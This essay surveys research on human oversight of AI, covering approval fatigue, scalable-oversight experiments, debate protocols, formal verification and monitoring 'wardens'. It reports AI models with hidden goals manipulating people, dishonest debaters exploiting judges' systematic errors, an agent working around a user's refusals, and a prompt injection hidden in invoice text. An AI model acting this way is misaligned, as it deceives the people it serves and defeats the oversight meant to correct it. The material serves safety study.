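Those models are now old, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones. But the 2025 political experiments found a related trade-off. When Hackenburg and colleagues had models pick the replies that a scoring system predicted would be most persuasive, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI does not publish what it changed in training, so outsiders can't tell whether human ratings contributed to the difference.

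### Approval fatigue

Programmers were among the first people to supervise AI agents all day. Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026).

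The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve even more. A better test is to give people commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this, and the website Hyrax reports that testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands and did not get worse with time.

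If the classifier and the person made their mistakes independently, using both would let through about 9.5% of the dangerous commands, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. At this level of attention, the person would stop about another 1.5% of the dangerous commands, but all of her work would be interrupted. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the comparison. The 89% figure also doesn't measure how many harmless commands the classifier blocks. But even if testers were half as attentive as ordinary users, ordinary users would still miss nearly three-quarters of the dangerous commands.

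Fatigue is only part of the problem, because even a rested person could not properly judge some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Problems with how users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request lacked information they needed. A request may show the command but not its effect, and a short, routine-looking command can run a script that does almost anything. Maria would have the same trouble if her agent asked her to approve "batch 114" without listing the payments in it.

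*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that people may keep approving an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, not because they trust it more. This matters if a company treats past approvals as a sign of what users want and lets the agent do more. Refusing requests doesn't always work either. One interviewee refused several, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit.

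*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) blames much of the weakness in human oversight on design. Users must pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is correct and safe and anticipating its possible consequences. Those who build agents mostly measure them by results such as speed and accuracy, so they have little reason to notice that users can't keep up. Few users check afterwards what the agent did. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions.

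*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity and Anthropic, which make AI agents, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their answers to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued in its answer that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person for approval. This is similar to the advice that Maria's firm delay only payments to new accounts.

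### When checking makes people surer of a wrong answer

Slower and more careful checking ought to help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in a set of experiments on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge AI work they could not evaluate unaided. Their paper from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence is titled *Confirmation Bias*, after the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

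In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that people can get good answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, more questioning went with worse results. Participants did best when they sent no messages, and they sent an average of 4.5 when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one.

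The researchers suggest that many participants simply answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. This can beat both the person and the model. If Maria knows 40% of the answers and the model gets 70% right, regardless of which ones she knows, she scores

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%.

Yet she has caught no errors on questions she couldn't already answer. When the questions are too hard for her to know any of the answers, she scores 70%, the same as the model alone. The strategy therefore provides no oversight on problems beyond her knowledge, where people most need it.

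The transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy. People also send more messages about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern even if every message helped. On a second test, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, the number of messages wasn't significantly related to success. That fits the explanation, because almost nobody could have known those answers beforehand.

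Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions after chatting freely with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. Half also saw AI-written arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and neither group beat it. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse than the model. Those who also saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model.

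The main experiment gave people far more time. The researchers recruited 106 British freelancers and asked each of them 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question:

1. Participants said how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always.
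3. Half of the participants also got AI-written suggestions for checking that answer.
4. Everyone rated the two answers again.
5. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final rating.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants with the suggestions got 73% right and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the suggestions did slightly worse, but this did not recur in the second wave. Participants each spent about 16 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question, and were no more accurate than someone who had accepted every AI answer unread.

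Doing research also made participants more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI, so they concluded it was probably right. One wrote that "more often than not, AI is correct".

People can reasonably become more confident in an AI's answer after searching for contrary evidence and finding none. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search finds contrary evidence for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Finding nothing should then raise confidence in an answer from 75% to about 80%, while finding contrary evidence should lower it to 33%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 66%, but in the experiment it rose. Participants must have misread some of the evidence they found, or missed evidence that was there and given too much weight to finding none.

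Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment can't isolate it because everyone saw the AI's answer before doing any research. There was no comparison group that did the same searches without seeing the answer. Ordinary websites may also mislead beginners on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Poor suggestions from the AI made the task harder for the half of the participants who received them. Experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to point a beginner towards the right answer.

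The research gave participants some sign of which answers were wrong, since their confidence rose less for those than for right ones. The researchers stress that they tested simple methods on non-experts, and that their results are little evidence of whether more elaborate forms of scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems, can work.

### What the law asks of overseers

Many laws and policies nevertheless depend on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found two problems. First, the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and lets the officials and companies responsible for an algorithm shift the blame to the person operating it.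 An employee who clicks a malicious link in a badly protected firm is blamed in a similar way.

Green proposed that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before it asks anyone to oversee the algorithm. However, the required evidence may not exist, and an agency could pick the most favourable study.

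The European Union's AI Act relies on overseers too. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and Gaube and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The suppliers have to design them so that the overseer can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
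- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

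The item on automation bias looks the weakest. The radiologists in the mammography study were specialists reading the kind of images they read every day, and reminding them that machines can be wrong might have changed little. Security training has also improved people's knowledge much more reliably than their behaviour. The power to override or stop a system is more concrete, but it helps only if the overseer can tell when to use it.

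Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is dual control, but two people who compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested match may well make the same mistake.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a more demanding standard. An overseer is effective only if she can intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance) and wants to do the job properly. Maria can intervene, because she can refuse a payment. But she may not know enough to recognise a problem if the agent shows her only a total, she may be exhausted after her two-hundredth request of the day, and she may not want to do the job properly if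 her manager complains whenever she delays a supplier's payment.

### When people oversee well

People sometimes improve on what an AI does alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But when the people were better than the AI at the task, the combination usually beat both. People who could do the task well were presumably better at telling when to accept the AI's help. This is encouraging for an accountant who checks an agent's invoices, but less so for anyone who checks work that the AI does better than they do.

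The same users who approve 97% of Claude Code's requests reject 39% of its plans, according to Hyrax. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do before it starts, so it arrives at a natural pause and concerns something the user cares about. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than dangerous mistakes in the plan, but the figure shows that users will say no when a question is worth reading.

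*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's measurements of agents in use, which suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically than less experienced users do, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong, which could be better than judging each command. It could also be worse, because an interruption may come after the harm. The measurements don't show which mistakes either group caught.

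Experts who tried an oversight task came to a similar view. Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many started by checking every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI tended to go wrong and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The study recorded how participants felt about these approaches, but not how many errors each approach caught. If the AI's mistakes do cluster, though, targeted checking could make better use of the time. Suppose 60% of the grading errors fall in a quarter of the answers. Someone who checks only that quarter has about a minute for each answer and could catch up to 60% of the errors, but will miss the other 40%.

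## Can oversight of AI work if its human judges can be misled?

Security keys protect Maria because their designers expected fake pages to fool her sometimes. Oversight of AI could start from a similar expectation. Its designers would state how often, and on what kinds of questions, they expect human judges to be wrong. They would test that assumption on real people, then build a procedure that stays safe as long as the assumption holds.

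This is harder than designing a login, because a security key works no matter what Maria thinks of the page, while a procedure for checking AI often has to rely entirely on someone's opinion.

### How debate is supposed to help

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a procedure meant to make the overseer's job easier. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winning system, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The debaters can narrow the argument to one disputed detail, so the judge doesn't have to follow all of it.

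Maria has no time to check her agent's claim that all 400 payments in a batch match their orders. But if an opposing AI finds a mismatch in payment 212, it can point to that payment, and Maria then only has to compare one invoice with one order.

Experiments give debate some support. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. In that setting, debate could produce better verdicts than consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer. The advantage was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

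In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but they still got more than two in five questions wrong. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0, so it is no evidence of a benefit.

Debaters can also cheat. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes studies with human debaters in which dishonest ones could win by using ambiguous language or making arguments whose flaws were very hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules that prevent the second tactic for some kinds of question, but leaves systematic errors in human input to future work. Even when the debaters reduce a dispute to one simple question,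 the judge may answer it wrongly, and a debater who knows which questions people get wrong can steer the debate towards them.

### Planning for a judge who is sometimes wrong

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a way to limit the damage. He models the human judge as an oracle, H, which in computer science means a source of answers that a procedure can consult but can't look inside. The proposal rests on one assumption about H, that it is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. In symbols,

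P(H(*x*) is wrong) ≤ ε,

where *x* is a question drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies the possible questions and how often each comes up. Nobody needs to know which questions people get wrong.

In this version of debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also picks a set of questions, making up at most a fraction ε of the total, and whenever the judge is asked one of them, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

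With 10,000 equally common questions and an ε of 1%, Bob can change the answers to up to 100. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, he changes it and wins. If her case needs a majority of 300 answers and 280 support her, she still has 180 after he reverses 100. Alice therefore wins only if her argument would survive errors on any 1% of questions.

This guards against people's real mistakes. If Alice tries to win with a false claim that people are inclined to believe, Bob can use his allowance to change their mistaken answers to correct ones, but he has to find the mistakes first. Irving's result applies to debaters with unlimited computing power, and he is less sure what happens with realistic ones. Alice also loses when her claim is true but her only argument for it is fragile, so her defeat doesn't show that she was wrong.

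In practice, Bob can't write down every question he would reject, because there may be far too many. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff starts afresh each time, so he can't adjust his decisions to suit how the debate is going. The organisers can also test him on a random sample of questions. If his limit is 1% but he rejects 3%, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 30 rejections instead of around ten at most. But Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

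### Debaters don't ask ordinary questions

The main difficulty is deciding which questions the judge's error rate, ε, applies to. Suppose people get 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, an error rate of 1%. Debaters then learn in training which questions help them win, and 80 of every 100 questions that reach the judge now come from the 100 that people get wrong. Even if she answers the other 20 correctly, she is wrong 80% of the time. She is no worse at answering questions than before, and the 1% figure was accurate for the ordinary questions.

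Bob's power doesn't solve this. If his 1% is a share of ordinary questions, he may pick all 100 of the troublesome ones. He can then correct every mistake, but he can also overrule the judge on most of the questions she hears, so Alice will struggle to win even when she is right. If his 1% is a share of the questions that come up in debates, he can change only one answer in 100, and the judge gets 80 of those 100 wrong.

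Irving points out that researchers can at least watch trained debaters to find out what they ask. They could then test people on those questions and discover the 80% error rate before relying on the judge. They would have to repeat the test after any further training, since the debaters may find new weak spots. In the hospital phishing trial, staff fell for some messages far more often than for others, which shows how misleading the wrong test can be.

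### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. The first was that researchers can't measure ε for many important questions, because those questions have no known correct answers to compare people's answers with.

Irving offered two replies. In some cases, people answer more accurately with more time, more expertise or a larger team, and comparing their quick answers with the better ones gives some idea of ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they want from it, then lower it a little.

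The first reply is sensible but can underestimate the error rate. If a quick judge and an expert panel disagree on 3% of questions, and the panel is right whenever they disagree, the quick judge is wrong on at least 3%. The comparison misses mistakes that both make, and those are the hardest systematic errors to guard against. The second reply is to make ε as large as the developers can, but that may still be smaller than people's true error rate. Irving himself said this option "isn't amazing".

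Dai's other objection was that few claims may have an argument that survives Bob's changes. In his example, an oracle replaces the human. It can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, which no general method can do. Alice and Bob debate one program. The oracle's answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all its answers, so Bob can change every one that would help Alice. She can win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

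Dai wasn't sure how relevant the example was, and asked whether Bob chooses his questions after hearing the topic. In the version with Cliff, Bob does, which makes the objection stronger. In his reply in the thread, Irving addresses only ε. The objection is most worrying for claims that rest on few judgements. Whether a particular AI system is hiding something may depend on a few dozen judgements about that system, and Bob could overturn all of them while changing far less than 1% of all answers.

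Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the theory needed a more complex account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a direction someone else has chosen. The Claude Code test supports him on tiredness, since people caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. An ε measured on fresh judges would therefore be too low for tired ones.

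### What later theory adds

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) penalises Alice for fragile arguments in a different way. She breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob either disputes one of these or tries to show that her case is too sensitive to small errors. She loses if he shows this.

Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do, the claim can be false only if at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 of 99 do, a single miscounted paper would make the claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rule stops her from winning with an argument like the second one.

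Each smaller claim can be the subject of another round. After three rounds, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or one in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times raises his chance of reaching one at least once to about 99%. That is far less work than examining all 99 × 99 × 99, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom level.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, but they assume the judge's answers are correct. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time would spoil the procedure in this example. An honest Alice would have a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 300 debates through the judge's mistakes, and a higher chance if Bob steered towards questions the judge gets wrong. Counting her defeats wouldn't help much, because a dishonest Alice might lose only 1.6% of the time.

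They also prove that, for this class of problems, no procedure that only asks people questions and collects their answers can do substantially better. To do better, designers would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their answers, which might include where they tend to go wrong.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) allow for human mistakes. In their procedure, a person puts an AI's claim through a series of small checks, rejects it if one fails, and accepts it after enough passes. They assume known limits on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out a check. From these they derive an upper limit on the chance that the person ever accepts a false claim, whatever the AI says.

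Choosing the checks at random can provide the first of those limits. Suppose Maria's agent claims that all 200 payments in a batch are correct when 20 are wrong. If she checks 29 at random, she has about a 96% chance of checking at least one wrong payment, and the agent can't influence which ones she checks. But if she misjudges 1% of correct payments as wrong, she will reject about a quarter of perfect batches. And if only one payment is wrong, her 29 checks have less than a 15% chance of including it.

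The proof covers only claims that are definitely true or false. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations, but with AI models in place of people, so nobody yet knows how reliably people would carry out the checks.

### Checks that persuasion cannot change

Some claims don't need a human judge, because a computer can check a proof of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the firm Theorem.

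Developers already test these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of inputs and watching for crashes. They can't try every input, since even a 100-byte file has about 10^241 possible contents. Claude wrote proofs that the test programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 MB. A separate program, Rocq, then checked the proofs. The results cover 239 entry points, the places where a test hands data to a library, and the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

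Rocq applies fixed rules, like the browser that compares two domains, so a confident tone has no effect on it. No one has to read the proof, either. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of code long. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit behind Lean, another proof checker, ran the code and the next day expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

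Proof checkers have had bugs too. But programmers have written the core of Lean in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. Two approvers who read the same email don't have that kind of independence.

### Someone has to choose what to prove

A person still has to judge whether the proved statement is the right one to prove. The proofs for the 123 libraries assume a simplified model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, and they don't rule out other kinds of bug. Maria's firm might get a proof that its agent pays only accounts on the approved list. If a fraudster then persuades someone to add his account to the list, the agent will pay him even though the proof is still correct.

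One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that finding bugs depends heavily on knowing which rules the software should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 software with 21 known bugs, each of which broke such a rule. When the model tried to write informal proofs that the code was correct, it found eight of the bugs if it had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 if the researchers supplied them. With a method closer to ordinary code review, it found 11 without the supplied rules and 20 with them. The test was small, and Anthropic's recent models could recall many of the older bugs from training, so the rules may have helped the model remember bugs as well as reason about the code.

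In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to say which properties of software they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified". He argues that the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker need outside review, but the proofs don't.

FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype for proving which AI model produced a given reply, illustrates his point. It exists as a paper, a set of Lean statements and running code. Its developers don't promise that the three match, so someone has to review the Lean statements by hand, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Even a correct specification can leave things out. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

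Judging a specification is still a better job for a person than approving an agent's actions one by one. A firm can spend a week on a one-page statement, have several people review it separately and use it for years. Nobody can take that much care over 200 requests a day. But much of what overseers care about has no agreed mathematical form. For example, it isn't clear how anyone would express "this AI system's report on a supplier is fair" in terms Rocq could check.

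### Can another AI protect the judge?

For tasks like that, a second AI could warn the judge when the first is manipulating her. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues tested this with 120 people. Each made four decisions while talking to an AI: whom to hire, how much access to give a coding agent, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or pick a fund with a high broker's fee.

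Some participants also had a warden, a second, less capable AI model that read the conversation. The warden could send the participant private advice but could not block anything. The manipulative AI got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one.

| Decision | Fall in the manipulator's success rate |
|---|---|
| Investment | 45 points |
| File access | 39 points |
| Board strategy | 38 points |
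| Hiring | 19 points (could be chance) |

The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, participants with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, for example, the warden tended to misclassify ordinary discussion of the candidates as steering. Some of these changes did little harm, since people who would not give the coding agent access to a folder usually offered to upload particular files instead.

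Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If one conversation in 100 is manipulative, then over 1,000 conversations a warden prevents three or four manipulated decisions and spoils about 85 good ones. At that rate, it does more good than harm only if a manipulated decision is at least 24 times as bad as a spoiled one. If the two are equally bad, about one conversation in five has to be manipulative for the warden to do as much good as harm, compared with half of the conversations in the experiment.

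Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, which would be a problem if an attacker could use the warden for his own purposes. The manipulative AI was told to pursue its hidden goal in conversation while staying in character, so we can't tell from this study how well a warden would cope with an adversary that knew about it and wrote messages to fool both the participant and the warden.

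### AI judges can be fooled too

An AI judge would not get tired, but AI models can be manipulated too. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations of 14 scenarios with AI models in the participant's role. Manipulative models achieved their hidden goals in 34.7% of cases, and adding a warden cut this to 12.3%. The warden also reduced the success of honest advisers by 14.8 percentage points, a larger drop than with human participants.

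Even a warden no more capable than the model it was protecting cut the manipulators' success rate to 13.5%, while a warden as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. This is encouraging for anyone who must supervise a system with a weaker one. The simulations don't show that AI models are harder to manipulate than people, because the scenarios and models differed from those in the human study.

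Kürtz (2026), in *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations*, argues that attackers can use what is essentially social engineering on AI agents. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An invoice might contain white text on a white background that tells Maria's agent to use a new bank account. She would not see the text, but the agent might obey it. Kürtz did no experiment, but the comparison is good because phishing also gets the victim to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them.

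AI judges have other biases that an opponent could exploit. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which AI judges favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judges had written them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate improved the judgements of humans but not those of weaker AI models.

An attacker can also practise on an AI judge. Someone who wants to deceive Maria gets perhaps two or three attempts before she becomes suspicious. If her firm uses a publicly available model, he can try 10,000 messages on his own copy and send only the one that works. The same message may also deceive the model at every other firm that uses it.

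AI judges can still be much better than people at some checks, as Claude Code's classifier was at stopping dangerous commands. Adding an AI judge helps a firm most when the judge tends to miss different things than the person it works with.

### Tasks with no clear test of success

Misjudgements could do the most damage when AI systems help to decide whether the next AI system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, warn that automating this research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. (Irving is a co-author.)

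Their argument is about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge with systematic errors. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can tell even if they can't explain how. It is much harder to decide what a laboratory test of honesty reveals about how a model will behave in the world. Experts may disagree, and nobody can safely settle the matter by giving a powerful system the chance to do serious harm.

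Training AI systems to produce research that reviewers approve of makes this worse, because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. These systems may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, one might name a file in a way that lets the model being tested recognize the test.

Pieces of evidence can also share an error, as two approvers can. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). To put numbers on this, suppose the odds that the model is scheming start even, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

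Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. Allowing for that possibility, the chance that the model is scheming is about 17%. Even if every paper reported its own experiment accurately, anyone who treated the ten as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 150.

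In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments and then the theory of relativity led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't rely on such correction, because a company might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Debate and similar methods, which break a task into smaller questions, may help only partly. Some of those questions will be fuzzy too, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated. Breaking up a task is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

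The paper makes a theoretical case and does not measure how often reviewers miss such errors. It suggests measuring this by giving non-experts tasks that experts can grade, or by using finished research problems that the AI has not seen. The same studies could produce the estimates of ε that Dai asked for, at least on questions that some people can answer reliably.

### When human judgement is the standard

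Even the best expert couldn't grade the answers to some questions. If a hospital asks an AI system how to allocate scarce beds, someone has to decide how much weight to give a patient's age and how much to give the time spent waiting. Facts matter to that decision but don't settle it. The hospital wants the policy to reflect what people think is fair, so it can't replace their judgement with a proof checker.

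Irving's assumption is also hard to apply here, because "wrong on at most 1% of questions" means little if the questions have no right answer. AISI's agenda avoids the problem by assuming that the quality of every output is knowable in theory. One could instead define an error as a judgement that people would withdraw if they knew more and thought for longer. But then somebody has to decide how much longer they should think and who should provide the information.

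*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters were more persuasive on subjective questions when they argued for the side that matched their own beliefs. If this holds generally, debates about values may favour whatever opinions the models picked up in training.

It may be easier to agree on rules for how an AI persuades people than on what they should conclude. Wachowiak and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on sound arguments, from manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits people's biases. A hospital need not decide which patients should get the beds before it forbids its AI system to invent figures or deadlines. Such a rule would not stop the system from presenting only the true facts that favour one side.

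The hospital could give staff more time to reflect. The AI's effect in the persuasion experiments mostly faded over several months, so staff who waited half a year might be less influenced by a single conversation. But they may forget good arguments along with bad ones, the system could persuade them again in the meantime, and patients need beds now. AISI lists as an open question whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts.

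People can also seek information that the AI did not choose. The hospital might ask patients and nurses for their views before anyone reads the system's recommendation. The order matters because the freelancers who did their own research after seeing GPT-4's answers became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. Sources may also be less independent than they look. If the nurses have been asking the same AI system for advice at home, interviews with 50 of them could mostly repeat the system's answers.

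Finally, the hospital can make the decision easy to reverse. It could try the new policy on one ward for three months and end it automatically unless staff vote to keep it. This limits the harm from a bad judgement, though it can't help a patient who dies during the trial because someone else got the bed. It also relies on staff to recognise a bad policy from its results. If the system has changed their idea of what is fair, they may sincerely consider the trial a success and vote to keep the policy. The hospital could add reviewers who have never used the system, but if they objected, it would be hard to tell whether the system had manipulated the staff or the outsiders had different values.
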